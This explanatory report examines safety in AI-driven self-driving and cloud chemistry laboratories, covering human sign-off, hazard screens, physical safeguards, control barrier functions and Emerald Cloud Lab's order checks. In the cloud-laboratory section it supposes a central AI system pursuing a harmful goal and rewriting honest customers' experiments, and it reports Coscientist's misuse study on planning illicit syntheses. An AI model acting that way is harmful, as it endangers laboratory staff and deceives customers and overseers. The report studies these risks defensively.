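Evidence on what happens over months comes from programming. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

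Approval rates for human-written code fell over the same period in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The proposed changes had not become smaller either. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers got used to approving the agents' work. They note that the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to write fewer comments. But better code would produce the same pattern, since it deserves more approvals and needs fewer comments. All four agents they compared received updates during the study, and nobody measured how many faults the reviewers missed. The study is a reason to check whether laboratory reviewers become less careful, but it does not prove that they do.

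Tobias and Wahab ask developers to make proposals as easy as possible to review by adding visual symbols and short plain-language summaries. Research in medicine suggests that such explanations may not be enough. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people rely on AI more when its output is harder to check, and explanations do not consistently prevent them from accepting wrong advice and occasionally increase their trust in the AI. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that physicians often kept or worsened their original answer after seeing a misleading one from a language model, and that showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The study's estimates were very imprecise.

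A summary written by the planner would also leave out any hazard the planner had missed. Reviewers would be better off with facts from another source, such as the calculated temperature rise, the total quantity of each reagent and how close each setting is to its limit.

### The case for keeping an expert in every cycle

Christoph Scheurer and Karsten Reuter of the Fritz Haber Institute argued in *Nature Catalysis* in 2025 that self-driving laboratories for catalysis need a person in the loop. The institute's *Not humans or robots, but humans and robots* (2025) explains their view that current AI can find the best experiments within a given framework but cannot question the framework or redefine the scientific problem. Their argument mainly concerns the direction of research. For example, a chemist may realise that the laboratory is optimising the wrong property even though every proposed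 experiment is safe.

The argument about hazards depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, give the example of how a pipette feels when something is wrong. Experienced chemists also know the quirks of their equipment and sense when to distrust an automated result. People must put this knowledge into words before they can turn it into a limit or a database entry, so a rule-based screen will miss the hazards that only tacit knowledge reveals.

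But someone who approves a procedure on a screen cannot feel the pipette. In the dye experiment on Google's platform, a person found the fault by watching a video of the robot, and the written commands would probably not have revealed it. Experts' tacit knowledge is therefore a better reason to have them watch experiments and inspect results than to have them sign off every proposal. It does support sign-off where an experienced reader can recognise the danger from the text, for instance by knowing that a mixture of that kind tends to thicken and stop the stirrer.

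Some of this knowledge can also be recorded, as when Delley and colleagues add experts' corrections to their training data. This works only after an expert has noticed a problem, so it reduces the need for experts gradually and only for problems that have already occurred.

da Silva and colleagues also worry about where future experts will come from. They draw on *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper in which Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people to handle rare failures while depriving them of the practice they need to handle them well. A young chemist who has mostly approved proposals on a screen may never learn what a reaction looks like when it starts to go wrong. More sign-off would not solve this problem, because reading proposals is not practice at the bench.

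Tobias and Wahab want humans to approve every plan and all executable code so that people who understand the experiment are responsible for it. They consider this critical to the long-term acceptance of self-driving laboratories. Sign-off can establish who is responsible even if it catches few hazards. It does this less well if the plan can change afterwards, so they also want the system to prevent changes after approval.

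The proposed review covers the hazards of the materials, how they are handled, mixed and disposed of, and how the laboratory would detect and contain a spill and shut down safely. Nobody could complete this review in five minutes for an unfamiliar procedure. It would be realistic for a plan that covers a whole plate or campaign, or in a laboratory that runs only a few experiments a day.

### The case for fixed limits and referral

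Liu and colleagues use a single approval of the campaign limits so that people handle exceptional decisions instead of routine ones. *PUDA* (2026), which describes control software for self-driving laboratories, applies a similar idea to equipment. People review a set of commands for each device beforehand. Agents can combine these commands into procedures but cannot rewrite the code behind them during an experiment. One careful review of a command can then protect every experiment that uses it. Two approved commands can still be dangerous in combination, and PUDA's developers leave device-specific safety limits to the drivers, interlocks, laboratory procedures or human review.

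The invented example shows why referral is attractive. Reading all 10,000 proposals would take 833 hours, compared with 42 under referral. If reviewers still missed 30% of the hazards, 3 of the 10 hazardous experiments would run instead of 3.7. The extra 791 hours would prevent less than one hazardous experiment. Reading everything would be safer only if reviewers missed fewer than 37% of the hazards, and they might well miss more after reading thousands of harmless proposals.

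The answer changes if the screen catches 30% of hazards instead of 90%, as it might if only an experienced chemist would recognise many of them. If reviewers then missed 30% of the hazards they read, 7.9 of the 10 would run under referral, because seven would never reach a person, but only 3 would run if reviewers read everything. The disagreement therefore depends on two quantities that nobody has measured in a working laboratory: how many hazards the screen misses but an expert would recognise, and how well experts keep recognising them when almost every proposal is harmless.

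The Toronto campaign provides neither number, because it included no chemical hazard screen and Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with approval of each measurement. They also did not test whether the system refers problems to a person, and if it fails to do so, it is no better than a system with no reviewers.

### Does it matter less if nobody is at the bench?

Automation can protect people even when human sign-off fails to catch a hazardous experiment. If a robot handles the reagents behind a barrier, a small explosion may destroy a vessel without injuring anyone. Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia describe a possible future laboratory where only robots work inside and people supervise remotely.

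If someone is within reach of the equipment for 5% of its running time, and the 3.7 hazardous experiments in the example go wrong at random times, an average of about 0.2 will go wrong near a person. In a conventional laboratory where a chemist attends every experiment, all 3.7 would. This reduction could matter more than any plausible improvement in reviewing.

But people may have to approach the equipment just when an accident is more likely. *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025) points out that automated systems still depend on people to set them up, supervise them and intervene frequently, so automation cannot remove the risk entirely. Someone who comes to clear a blocked tube, for example, arrives when the experiment is already behaving abnormally. A fire or toxic gas can also spread beyond the equipment. Keeping people at a distance is a good reason to automate dangerous work, but it does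 not determine who should approve that work, since a chemist can review a proposal just as well from an office.

### An experiment that could decide

A laboratory could measure how often its reviewers catch dangerous proposals by planting some in their queue. Reviewers would know that this happens but not which proposals are planted. A separate block in the equipment software would have to stop the planted experiments from running even if reviewers approved them.

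The trial would randomly assign reviewers to two groups with the same screen and campaign limits. One group would read every proposal, and the other only those the screen referred. Some planted hazards should be ones the screen normally catches, such as a listed incompatibility. Others should be ones it passes but an experienced chemist might recognise. Near misses that staff caught through experience would be a good source, because hazards invented for the test are likely to be easy to put into words.

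The planted hazards also have to be rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test of this kind with AI agents as the reviewers, checking drafts that contained either no error or one wrong figure. The researchers controlled the error rate and told the reviewers what it was. Almost every reviewer checked either everything or nothing, and switched at roughly the error rate where checking became worthwhile. People may not change so abruptly, but a trial in which one proposal in ten is dangerous would probably make them more alert than they are in ordinary work. The time allowed also matters. The AI reviewers caught 32% of the errors when allowed one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine.

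The trial would need about 120 planted hazards per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 30% and 15%, if the decisions were independent, and more if each reviewer judged many of the hazards. With one planted hazard per 100 proposals, the group that reads everything would have to review 12,000 proposals, which would take about 1,000 hours at five minutes each. Several laboratories would probably have to share the work. Ideally, they would spread it over months so that they could compare each reviewer's first weeks with later ones.

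The trial would support routine approval if the group that reads everything caught many of the hazards that the screen had passed, and still did so after several months. If that group caught few of them, the laboratory could use the review hours to improve the screen or examine referred experiments more thoroughly. A reviewer who refuses everything would catch every hazard, so the trial should also count how many harmless experiments each group refuses.

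## What stops an experiment that becomes dangerous while it runs?

Hazard screens and human reviewers both miss some dangerous experiments, and a sound plan can still go wrong if a pump fails or a vial cracks. A laboratory therefore needs safeguards that act during the run. The most dependable ones work regardless of the planner's instructions, and some need neither software nor electricity.

### Safeguards that don't depend on the planner

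A spring-loaded relief valve opens to let gas out when the pressure in a vessel exceeds a set value. A rupture disk does the same job with a thin membrane that bursts. *Safe-SDL* places these devices as the last layer of protection, after normal control and automatic shutdown, because they still work if the whole control system fails. They have to be large enough for the worst credible case, because the pressure keeps rising if a reaction makes gas faster than they can release it.

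An over-temperature cut-out switches off the heater above a set temperature. It needs its own sensor. If the main thermometer slips out of the flask, the controller reads room temperature and keeps heating, and a cut-out that relies on the same thermometer won't react either.

A gas detector can sound an alarm or shut off a gas supply, but many detectors respond only to particular gases. A hydrogen detector, for example, may not detect the chlorine produced when bleach and acid mix in a waste bottle. An enclosure keeps splashes and fragments away from people, and its door can have an interlock, a device that blocks or stops an operation when a condition is not met. For example, the interlock can stop the robot when someone opens the door.

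An emergency stop works only if someone is there to press it, so it offers little protection overnight. It may also fail to halt a step that is already running. The one in the Toronto campaign, which nobody tested, would block new measurements but let the current one finish.

Some processes are too fast for anyone to stop. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of flash Joule heating, which uses a burst of electricity to heat a material above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. For such processes, it recommends limiting the total energy available so that even a complete failure cannot release more than the equipment can withstand. A chemist can similarly dilute a mixture so that the heat of the reaction cannot boil it, even if the cooling fails.

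### Why stopping can be dangerous

Fail-safe design means equipment moves to its safest state when it loses power or a signal. The safest state depends on the part. A valve that feeds reagent should close, while a valve that supplies cooling water should open. A safety circuit should carry current during normal operation, so that a broken wire triggers a shutdown instead of disabling the alarm.

A laboratory can't just switch everything off, because stopping a stirrer can let unreacted reagent build up. Suppose a pump drips a reagent into a flask of tetrahydrofuran over 30 minutes, and the complete reaction would warm the mixture by 56 K if no heat escaped. If the stirrer stops but the pump runs for another 10 minutes, a third of the reagent may collect in a separate layer without reacting. When the stirrer restarts, that third could react almost at once and warm the mixture by about 19 K.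 A mixture at 60 °C would reach about 79 °C, well above the solvent's boiling point.

An interlock should stop the reagent pump whenever the stirrer stops, and the stirrer should not restart automatically. Stopping a pump can also create a hazard. If a cooling pump stops, the reaction continues without cooling. If a flow reactor's pump stops, the mixture stays in the heated section longer than planned and may decompose or block the tube.

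An emergency stop that cuts power to the whole bench would turn off the heater, but also the stirrer, the cooling and the extractor fan. A better arrangement puts the heater and reagent pumps on a circuit that the stop cuts, and the cooling and ventilation on another that stays on.

### What the industrial robot standard covers

Stopping a robot arm suddenly can also create a hazard, because the arm may be holding an open flask. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). Part 1 covers the robot itself, and part 2 covers the complete installation.

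Part 1 has separate requirements for three kinds of stop. A person triggers an emergency stop, a safeguard such as a door switch triggers a protective stop, and a normal stop halts the robot in routine operation. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, a normal stop should not make the robot release its load unintentionally. Having a normal stop should also discourage operators from using the emergency stop for routine pauses.

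Other clauses cover power loss, speed, stopping distance and cybersecurity. A restart interlock keeps a stopped robot still until someone resets it, which matters if a planner could send the next command as soon as the power returns. IDEC, which sells safety equipment, lists remote control and a single point of control among the new topics in part 2. With a single point of control, an agent cannot start an arm that a technician is operating locally.

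The ISO standard excludes many of the hazards in a chemistry laboratory, including those from loads such as acids and bases, from use in potentially explosive environments, and from the movement of robots on mobile platforms. Part 2 has the same exclusions and also excludes hazards from processing materials such as pharmaceuticals. An arm can therefore meet the standard and still spill acid or ignite solvent vapour, so the laboratory has to assess those hazards separately.

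The standard also assumes a workplace that excludes the public and admits only working adults. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) notes that the standard's principles can still guide the design of robots outside its scope.

### How a control barrier function limits a heater

A cut-out acts only after the temperature has reached its limit. *Safe-SDL* also proposes correcting the planner's commands earlier, by means of a control barrier function. This is a function *h* that measures how far the equipment is from a limit. It is positive on the safe side and zero at the limit. The software allows *h* to fall only at a rate that shrinks as the limit approaches:

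d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

The constant *γ* sets how quickly the equipment may approach the limit. Suppose a mixture must not exceed 80 °C, its temperature *T* is now 75 °C, and *γ* is 0.1 per minute. The function is *h* = 80 − *T*, so the rule becomes

d*T*/d*t* ≤ 0.1 × (80 − 75) = 0.5 K per minute.

If the planner requests a heating rate of 2 K per minute, the software reduces it to 0.5 K per minute, the closest permitted rate. The requested rate would have brought the mixture to 80 °C in two and a half minutes. At the highest permitted rate, the mixture reaches 78.2 °C after 10 minutes and 79.8 °C after 30, but never reaches 80 °C. At 60 °C, the rule would allow 2 K per minute, so the software would leave the same request unchanged.

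When there are several limits, such as temperature, pressure and the distance between two robots, a command has to satisfy all of them at once. A larger *γ* interferes less while the equipment is far from a limit, but requires a sharper correction near it, which the heater or motor may be unable to deliver.

The guarantee also depends on a model of how the equipment responds. *Safe-SDL* writes this model as

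d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*

where *x* is the state of the equipment and *u* is the command. The term *f*(*x*) covers what happens without any command, including reaction heat and heat loss, and *g*(*x*)*u* is the effect of the command.

Suppose the reaction warms the mixture by 1 K per minute, but *f*(*x*) omits this. At 75 °C the software lets the heater add 0.5 K per minute, so the temperature rises by 1.5 K per minute. The mixture passes 80 °C after about four minutes. The software has turned the heater off by then, but the reaction keeps warming the mixture. With a powerful cooler, the software would start cooling above 80 °C, but it would cool too little because *f*(*x*) still omits the reaction's heat, and the temperature would settle at 90 °C.

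A correct model doesn't help if the cooling is too weak. The software now correctly calculates that, at 75 °C, the cooler must remove 0.5 K per minute to limit the total rise to 0.5 K per minute. If the cooler can remove only 0.3 K per minute, no command can meet that limit. The mixture warms by 0.7 K per minute and passes 80 °C after about seven minutes. Real reactions usually speed up as they warm, so this could happen sooner. The method assumes that the controls can influence the temperature enough, and the laboratory has to confirm this before the run, for example by comparing the fastest expected heat release with the cooler's capacity.

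*Safe-SDL* recommends running these checks on dedicated hardware, separate from the planner, and mathematically verifying the most critical code. Verification can confirm that the code applies the rule correctly, but not that the model includes every source of heat. The paper leaves deployment results to a future version, so its barrier function is still an untested design for protecting reactors.

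### Steps that cannot be undone

Barrier functions assume continuous measurement and control, but a planner sends separate commands, and the equipment's state may change before a command is complete. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds a protocol that treats each operation as a transaction, an idea from databases. Adding 2 millilitres of catalyst to a reactor would involve the following phases.

1. Create. The planner requests the addition, and the software records the request and the reasoning behind it.
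2. Read. The software reserves the pump and the reactor so that no other program can use them, and it records the current sensor readings.
3. Undergo. A digital twin simulates the addition from beginning to end, because the temperature could exceed a limit briefly and then return to normal.
4. Test. The software compares the simulation with the laboratory's operational design domain and other safety limits.
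5. Do. The pump adds the catalyst. If the sensor readings differ too much from the prediction, the software aborts the operation.
6. Confirm. The software checks that the result matches the request and releases the pump and reactor.

*Safe-SDL* calls for "appropriate rollback" after a failure, much as a database can restore both balances when a bank transfer fails halfway. Rollback is straightforward in the first four phases, when nothing has moved. During the fifth, the pump may already have added 1.2 millilitres of catalyst. The software can release its reservations and correct the inventory, but it can't remove the catalyst from the mixture.

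A reaction that becomes dangerous needs a chemical response, such as cooling, dilution or an added ingredient that stops it. Each can create a new hazard. For example, added liquid may overfill the vessel or release gas. Someone therefore has to plan the response and screen it for hazards before the experiment starts.

Automatic retries are also riskier in a laboratory than in a database. If the pump adds the catalyst but its confirmation gets lost, the software may repeat the command and double the dose. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving every command a unique label so that the software can recognise a repeat. It also distinguishes commands a device has accepted from those it has completed. Operations with irreversible physical effects would carry a mark that lets the software require a higher level of approval or forbid automatic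 retries.

### Monitoring and recording the whole run

The same framework would monitor three quantities throughout an experiment: temperature, the force with which the robot touches an object, and its distance from protected glassware. The software divides each remaining margin by a fixed scale, so that it can compare degrees, newtons and millimetres, and then takes the smallest:

*m* = min{(*T*max − *T*)/*s*₁, (*F*max − *F*)/*s*₂, (*d* − *d*min)/*s*₃}

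Suppose the temperature is 75 °C with a limit of 80, the force is 6 newtons with a limit of 10, and the robot is 25 millimetres from a flask but must stay at least 20 away. Dividing the gap between each reading and its limit by scales of 10 °C, 10 newtons and 50 millimetres gives margins of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the laboratory requires every margin to be at least 0.2, the software stops the run because the robot is too close to the flask, even though the temperature and force are acceptable.

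The monitor would also stop the run if a reading became too old or a regular signal from the equipment failed to arrive. It would keep checking during long waits, when the planner has nothing to do but a reaction may still be releasing heat. In the quantum dot experiment by Bai and colleagues, for example, such a monitor could have stopped the run when gaps appeared in the temperature record.

An auditable laboratory keeps records that let someone reconstruct what happened. Zhang and colleagues want linked records of each proposal, safety decision, command, acknowledgement, completion and corrective step, so that an investigator could distinguish a bad proposal from a blocked command or a broken device. The current software adds to its log without rewriting earlier entries, but someone with administrator access could still alter them.

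Zhang and colleagues have built the control engine, the connections to devices and the basic log, but the safety monitor and the more detailed records are still proposals. They plan to test slipping grippers, lost messages and overheating, and to count both missed hazards and unnecessary stops. Even if the monitor works, it would miss a violation that begins and ends between two readings. It also wouldn't cover pressure or toxic gas, which they say need separate controls and human approval.

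### Chemist Eye

Sensors on a reactor can't detect that someone has collapsed or that a robot is driving towards a fire. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera system for a self-driving laboratory at the University of Liverpool. The laboratory has three mobile robots, whose lithium batteries could make a fire worse.

Some cameras record colour and distance, and infrared cameras measure the temperature at chosen places, such as a hotplate. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, check whether people are wearing lab coats and whether anyone is on the floor. The system can then play a spoken warning, message the staff, freeze the robots or send them elsewhere.

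Munguia-Galeano and colleagues report success rates of 88% for spotting possible hazards and 95% for decisions about the robots. All the tests replayed recordings from the laboratory in simulation. Nobody started a fire, and people knelt or crawled to imitate an accident.

The 88% figure measures how often the system interprets a scene correctly, but the paper doesn't specify which tests it comes from. In simple images, the better model identified lab coats correctly 97.5% of the time and posture 97% of the time. In a harder set of images with up to three people, some partly hidden, the two main models scored 86.1% and 90.3% on posture, an average of about 88%.

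On the harder images, the better vision-language model missed 2.9% of people on the floor and wrongly flagged 17% of those who were not. A conventional program that tracks body positions wrongly flagged 2.3% but missed 36.7% of the people on the floor. The program took 9 milliseconds per image, compared with 12 seconds for the vision-language model. A laboratory might still prefer the slower model because it misses far fewer people on the floor.

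The 95% figure measures how often a model found acceptable positions for all three robots. A choice failed if it blocked a robot, named a position that did not exist or left a robot too close to the hazard. In simulated accidents, the better of the two local models succeeded in 19 of 20 trials when other software had first removed the unsafe positions from its list. Without a list, it succeeded in 7 of 20.

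The fire trials followed the same pattern. That model succeeded in 18 of 20 trials with the filtered list, 7 of 20 without a list, and 3 of 20 with an unfiltered list. Filtering the list therefore accounted for most of the model's success, and a simple rule that picks from the same list might perform as well as the model. Twenty trials are also too few for a precise estimate. Nineteen successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate between about 75% and almost 100%.

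The infrared camera reports a high temperature in about 0.3 seconds, but only at the places it monitors. The tests used an alarm threshold of 55 °C, which an ordinary reaction at 60 °C would exceed, so a laboratory would need a separate threshold for each place. A solvent fire can spread within seconds, before the robots could move away. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues conclude that the models are "not yet trustworthy for making autonomous safety-related decisions" and are more promising for alerting people.

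### Repairing a fault from a distance

After an alarm, remote control could let someone fix the fault without approaching the equipment. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a system in which an operator steers a robot arm with a three-dimensional mouse while watching video from a camera on its wrist.

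Six people with little experience of remote control made 86 attempts to fix three staged faults. They had to finish moving a vial after the robot stopped halfway, replace a missing vial holder, or pick up a dropped vial. In one control mode, a single knob controlled all movement. In the other, separate keys handled two of the rotations. The overall success rate was 70.5% with the single knob and 80.4% with the separate keys, which were also 25.6 seconds faster on average.

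The improvement is plausible because accidentally tilting a vial can jam it in its holder, but the number of attempts is small. For the interrupted transfer, successes rose from 10 to 12 out of 14 attempts (71% to 86%). Roughly one attempt in five still failed with the better controls. An attempt counted as a failure if, for instance, the arm collided with something, overextended or triggered its force limit. In a lab handling hazardous chemicals, such a failure could make the arm drop a vial and spill its contents.

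Practice helped considerably in a second study, in which eight people steered the arm around obstacles to line up its camera with a marker. Fewer than half succeeded on each of the first two attempts, but everyone did on the sixth. Attempts took about 40 seconds on average after a demonstration of possible routes, compared with 77 seconds before it. Because the demonstration always came after six practice attempts, its effect can't be separated from that of experience.

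Wu and colleagues also demonstrated the arm cleaning up a simulated chemical spill and disposing of waste, but without a measured success rate. The system doesn't diagnose faults, so someone has to notice the problem and work out what to do. It is therefore better suited to recovery once the equipment is in a safe state than to stopping a runaway reaction.

### Speed, coverage and testing

The table compares these approaches. For the physical devices, a laboratory still has to choose the right size and setting.

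| Approach | What it detects | How fast it acts | Tested on real faults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve or rupture disk | Excess pressure | As soon as the pressure reaches the setting | Established industrial equipment |
| Over-temperature cut-out | High temperature at its sensor | When the sensor reaches the setting | Established industrial equipment |
| Control barrier function | A command that would approach a modelled limit too fast | Continuously in theory | No results in *Safe-SDL* |
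| Transaction protocol | A simulated violation, or readings that differ from the prediction | Mostly before the operation starts | No measured results in *Safe-SDL* |
| Auditable execution | Heat, contact force, lack of clearance, missing readings | Not yet measured | No |
| Chemist Eye | Hot spots, missing lab coats, people on the floor | 0.3 seconds for heat, about 4 to 18 for images | No, only replayed recordings |
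| Remote control | Nothing by itself; a person must notice the fault | Tens of seconds once an operator is ready | Staged faults on a real arm, without hazardous chemicals |

The newer systems cover situations that a relief valve or cut-out cannot, but the evidence for them is the weakest, and most of them need working software, sensors and a network. A laboratory should therefore add them to its physical safeguards without removing any.

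The laboratory can also test much of this equipment safely by filling the reactor with water. Staff could unplug the stirrer, lift the thermometer out of the liquid, disconnect the network or cut the power, and then record which devices stopped and how long each response took. Restoring the power would show whether anything restarted without permission. The test would not reproduce the heat or gas from a reaction, so the laboratory would still need calculations for the cooling and the relief valve.

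## How do cloud laboratories decide which experiments to accept?

In a cloud laboratory, the customer writes the instructions, ships any special materials and downloads the results, while the laboratory's robots and technicians do the physical work. Before starting an experiment, the laboratory needs to know whether its equipment can run it, whether it could hurt anyone, and whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it.

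Emerald Cloud Lab (ECL), an American company that launched its service in 2014, is one of the largest commercial cloud laboratories, if not the largest, according to Tobias and Wahab. It publishes its terms and much of its software manual. These documents show what the company promises to check, but not how often it refuses an order or how many bad orders it misses.

### An order from account to data

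Under the *ECL Terms of Service Agreement* (2023) of Emerald Cloud Lab (ECL), a customer needs an account with a valid e-mail address and is responsible for everything that happens under that account, even without their knowledge. To order experiments, they must also belong to a "finance team" whose bills a person or organisation has taken responsibility for paying. ECL probably learns more about the customer from the payment than from the e-mail address. The agreement describes no other identity check, though ECL's separate policies may add one.

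She then writes the experiment in ECL's own programming language, by hand or through its Command Center software. ECL's software can check the code before she orders anything. For warming and mixing, Emerald Cloud Lab's *ValidExperimentIncubateQ* (2018) documents a function that runs a series of tests on the samples and settings. The function returns "True" if every test passes and "False" otherwise, and she can print the list of tests to see which failed.

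At Emerald Cloud Lab, a user's experiment waits in an online cart until she confirms it. According to the lab's *Experiment Tracking And Management*, she can later return it to the cart or cancel it permanently. A confirmed experiment needs a "thread", a paid slot for running one experiment at a time. If all her threads are busy, the experiment joins a backlog, which she can reorder.

The experiment's next status is "Accepted", which the agreement defines as waiting for instruments, materials or other resources. The status does not in itself mean that somebody has approved the experiment.

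Meanwhile, she ships her samples. She has to disclose what they are and ensure they are not radioactive, highly volatile or otherwise dangerous. ECL is a Biosafety Level 2 facility, so it can handle biological material of moderate risk but nothing that requires stricter containment. If a sample contains a potentially hazardous substance that is new to ECL, she must submit a "model", the standard description that ECL's software uses for a material, and ECL must certify it before accepting the sample.

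Robots do much of the work, and technicians do whatever is too difficult or too expensive to automate. In 2022, a Guardian journalist toured the laboratory through a camera on a wheeled robot, which ECL's chief executive steered from his home. There were no scientists on the floor, only a few staff who loaded the instruments by following on-screen instructions. Friday night was the busiest time of the week, because customers scheduled experiments to run over the weekend.

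ECL keeps a record of each experiment. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Object[Protocol]* lists fields for the author, the script that created the experiment, the dates when it was confirmed, queued and started, and each checkpoint it has passed. Other fields cover the robot's log, the pressure of the gas supplies, and whether a person or a robot divided the samples. If a technical problem stops an experiment, the record links to the experiment that replaces it.

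Afterwards, the chemist can download her raw data, which stay private unless she publishes them. If something looks wrong, she can ask ECL's diagnostics team to investigate. Tobias and Wahab write that one drawback of cloud laboratories is that it is hard to find out exactly how a sample was handled, and records like these make it easier.

### Which checks concern safety?

Most of the automatic checks in this process test whether an experiment can run. The table lists them separately from the checks on safety and legitimacy.

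| Stage | What ECL's documents describe | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A valid e-mail address and someone responsible for payment | Who pays, and indirectly who the customer is |
| Code | Automatic tests of the samples and settings | Whether the experiment can run |
| Ordinary samples | The customer discloses what they are | Safety, if the customer is honest and correct |
| New hazardous substances | ECL certifies the description before accepting the sample | Safety |
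| Restricted substances | The customer supplies legal documents | Legitimacy |
| Queue | The experiment waits for instruments and materials | Whether the experiment can run |
| Any stage | ECL may inspect, refuse or cancel the experiment | Safety and legitimacy, at ECL's discretion |

A valid program, like a command that fits a schema, can still describe a dangerous experiment. The incubation function would presumably reject a setting that the equipment can't reach, but its documentation mentions no test for whether the warmed mixture would release gas or catch fire.

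ECL's agreement leaves most of the judgement about safety to the customer, who is "solely responsible" for describing the experiment properly and ensuring that it poses no hazard to ECL or its staff. The customer must also guarantee that a skilled person would not consider the experiment dangerous. ECL can claim compensation if the customer is wrong. This gives customers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't help them recognise hazards they have never heard of, and it won't deter someone who has used a false name.

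ECL may inspect any code, sample or experiment for safety and refuse to run an experiment for any reason. It may also destroy or return material that endangers the laboratory. If it suspends a customer, the customer's queued experiments do not start, and ECL decides whether those already running should finish.

Cloud laboratories say they review all scheduled experiments and can reject any that look illegal or dangerous. Emerald Cloud Lab's (ECL's) agreement gives it the right to review and reject experiments but doesn't oblige it to review every order. The general fields in ECL's experiment record don't include the experiment's purpose or a safety reviewer's name. ECL may keep that information elsewhere, but an outsider can't tell from these documents whether a person with the right training has read a particular order.

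The documents are also weak evidence about reactive chemistry. Emerald Cloud Lab's web page *Transcend the LAB* lists synthetic and medicinal chemistry as "coming soon". A laboratory that mainly analyses samples and does biological work has less need for the heat and gas calculations described earlier than one that makes new compounds.

### Who knows what the experiment is for?

In an ordinary laboratory, the person who mixes the chemicals usually knows what the experiment is for and what the mixture should look like. If it starts to foam, she can lower the heat or call a colleague. Her supervisor knows roughly what she is working on and may ask about an unexpected delivery.

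Remote access divides this knowledge. The customer knows the experiment's purpose but isn't there to see the vial. The technician can see the vial but may know only that it goes to a heater next, and can't tell whether foam is normal. The software has every step of the procedure but no reliable information about its purpose. Tobias and Wahab conclude that cloud laboratories are less likely than traditional ones to have a knowledgeable person step in before an accident.

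A laboratory could restore some of this knowledge by asking customers to describe what a technician should expect to see and when to stop the run. For instance, the chemist might write that her samples should stay clear and not give off gas. A technician who saw bubbles would then know to stop and call someone, even without understanding the reaction.

The division matters even more for misuse, because a malicious customer can leave out the experiment's purpose and each step may look routine to the technician who carries it out. Technicians could still report a mislabeled sample or one that behaves strangely, but they can't be expected to work out the customer's intentions from one step.

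Customers who design experiments for a cloud laboratory don't face the physical risk if something goes wrong; the employees of the company that runs the laboratory do. In the United States, OSHA's rule on prior approval applies to that company as their employer, and the company can't pass this duty on to customers by making them promise that their experiments are safe.

Some attacks would not involve a malicious customer. Tobias and Wahab warn that the remote location of cloud laboratories may make them attractive targets for sabotage. If a cloud laboratory offered a central AI system, an intruder who took it over could rewrite the experiments of many honest customers at once. The system could do the same if it pursued a harmful goal. Checking customers' identities would not prevent this, so the laboratory would also need to compare the code it is about to run with the code the customer approved.

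### When the customer uses an AI agent

ECL's agreement permits use "only by a human being", through its software or its programming interface. Customers need written permission for scripts or robots that access the service beyond its intended use. A researcher who reads an agent's code and submits it herself would seem to comply, but an agent that places orders on its own would probably need ECL's permission. The rule is hard to enforce because an agent's code can look the same as a person's. Tobias and Wahab think some subscribers may already be using autonomous AI without publishing the work.

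Coscientist is the best-known early system to connect a language model to a cloud laboratory. Gabe Gomes's group at Carnegie Mellon University described it in *Nature* in December 2023. It used GPT-4 to search the web, plan experiments and write code. Its main chemical demonstration, a pair of well-known reactions that join carbon atoms, ran on a small liquid-handling robot with a heating and shaking module, and people moved the plates by hand.

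Coscientist read the documentation for ECL's programming language and wrote code to analyse a standard sample by liquid chromatography, which separates the components of a mixture. The code ran, but the instrument injected an air bubble along with the sample. Checking the code could not have caught this, because the fault was in the physical handling of the sample.

Gomes and his colleagues also studied misuse by asking the system to plan syntheses of illicit compounds. Tobias and Wahab quote their conclusion that it "significantly reduces the entry barrier" for malicious people with little knowledge. Gomes and his colleagues withheld the full code and prompts until the United States had regulated such uses of AI, and released a simplified version. They also argued that fully monitored cloud laboratories are safer than machines that are merely connected to the internet, because the large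 ones screen and monitor what they run.

That argument is reasonable, but the study did not test it. Testing it would have meant submitting disguised harmful orders, with the laboratory's consent and a block on execution, and counting how many its staff or software stopped.

**SAMPLE and Ginkgo.** Two biological projects are better evidence that AI can run long campaigns through a cloud laboratory. In SAMPLE, published in 2024, an agent in Philip Romero's group at the University of Wisconsin designed enzymes and sent instructions to Strateos, a cloud laboratory. Strateos assembled the genes, made the enzymes and measured their heat tolerance. According to Tobias and Wahab, the agent found enzymes at least 12 °C more heat-stable than the originals after testing less than 2% of the possible combinations. Strateos has since stopped selling public subscriptions and now builds private cloud laboratories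 at its customers' sites.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger campaign in February 2026. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein without living cells, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 of them on 580 plates. Making the protein cost 40% less than with the previous best method. Before each design was run, software checked that the equipment could carry it out. People still handled the reagents and improved the laboratory procedure.

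At three minutes each, reading 36,000 proposals would have taken 1,800 hours, so automatic validation was the only practical way to check them individually. But this validation, like ECL's, was meant to exclude experiments that couldn't run. Both projects made proteins in cell-free mixtures, which avoids growing organisms and involves little of the heat, pressure or toxic gas that can make chemistry dangerous. The projects show that remote orders, robots and data transfer can work at scale, but they provide hardly any evidence about chemical safety.

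Tobias and Wahab point out that in biological work, small volumes may not limit the harm if an organism that can multiply escapes. A cloud laboratory therefore has to consider what the material in a biological order could do if it escaped, even when the quantity is tiny.

### Screening for misuse, and the rules that apply

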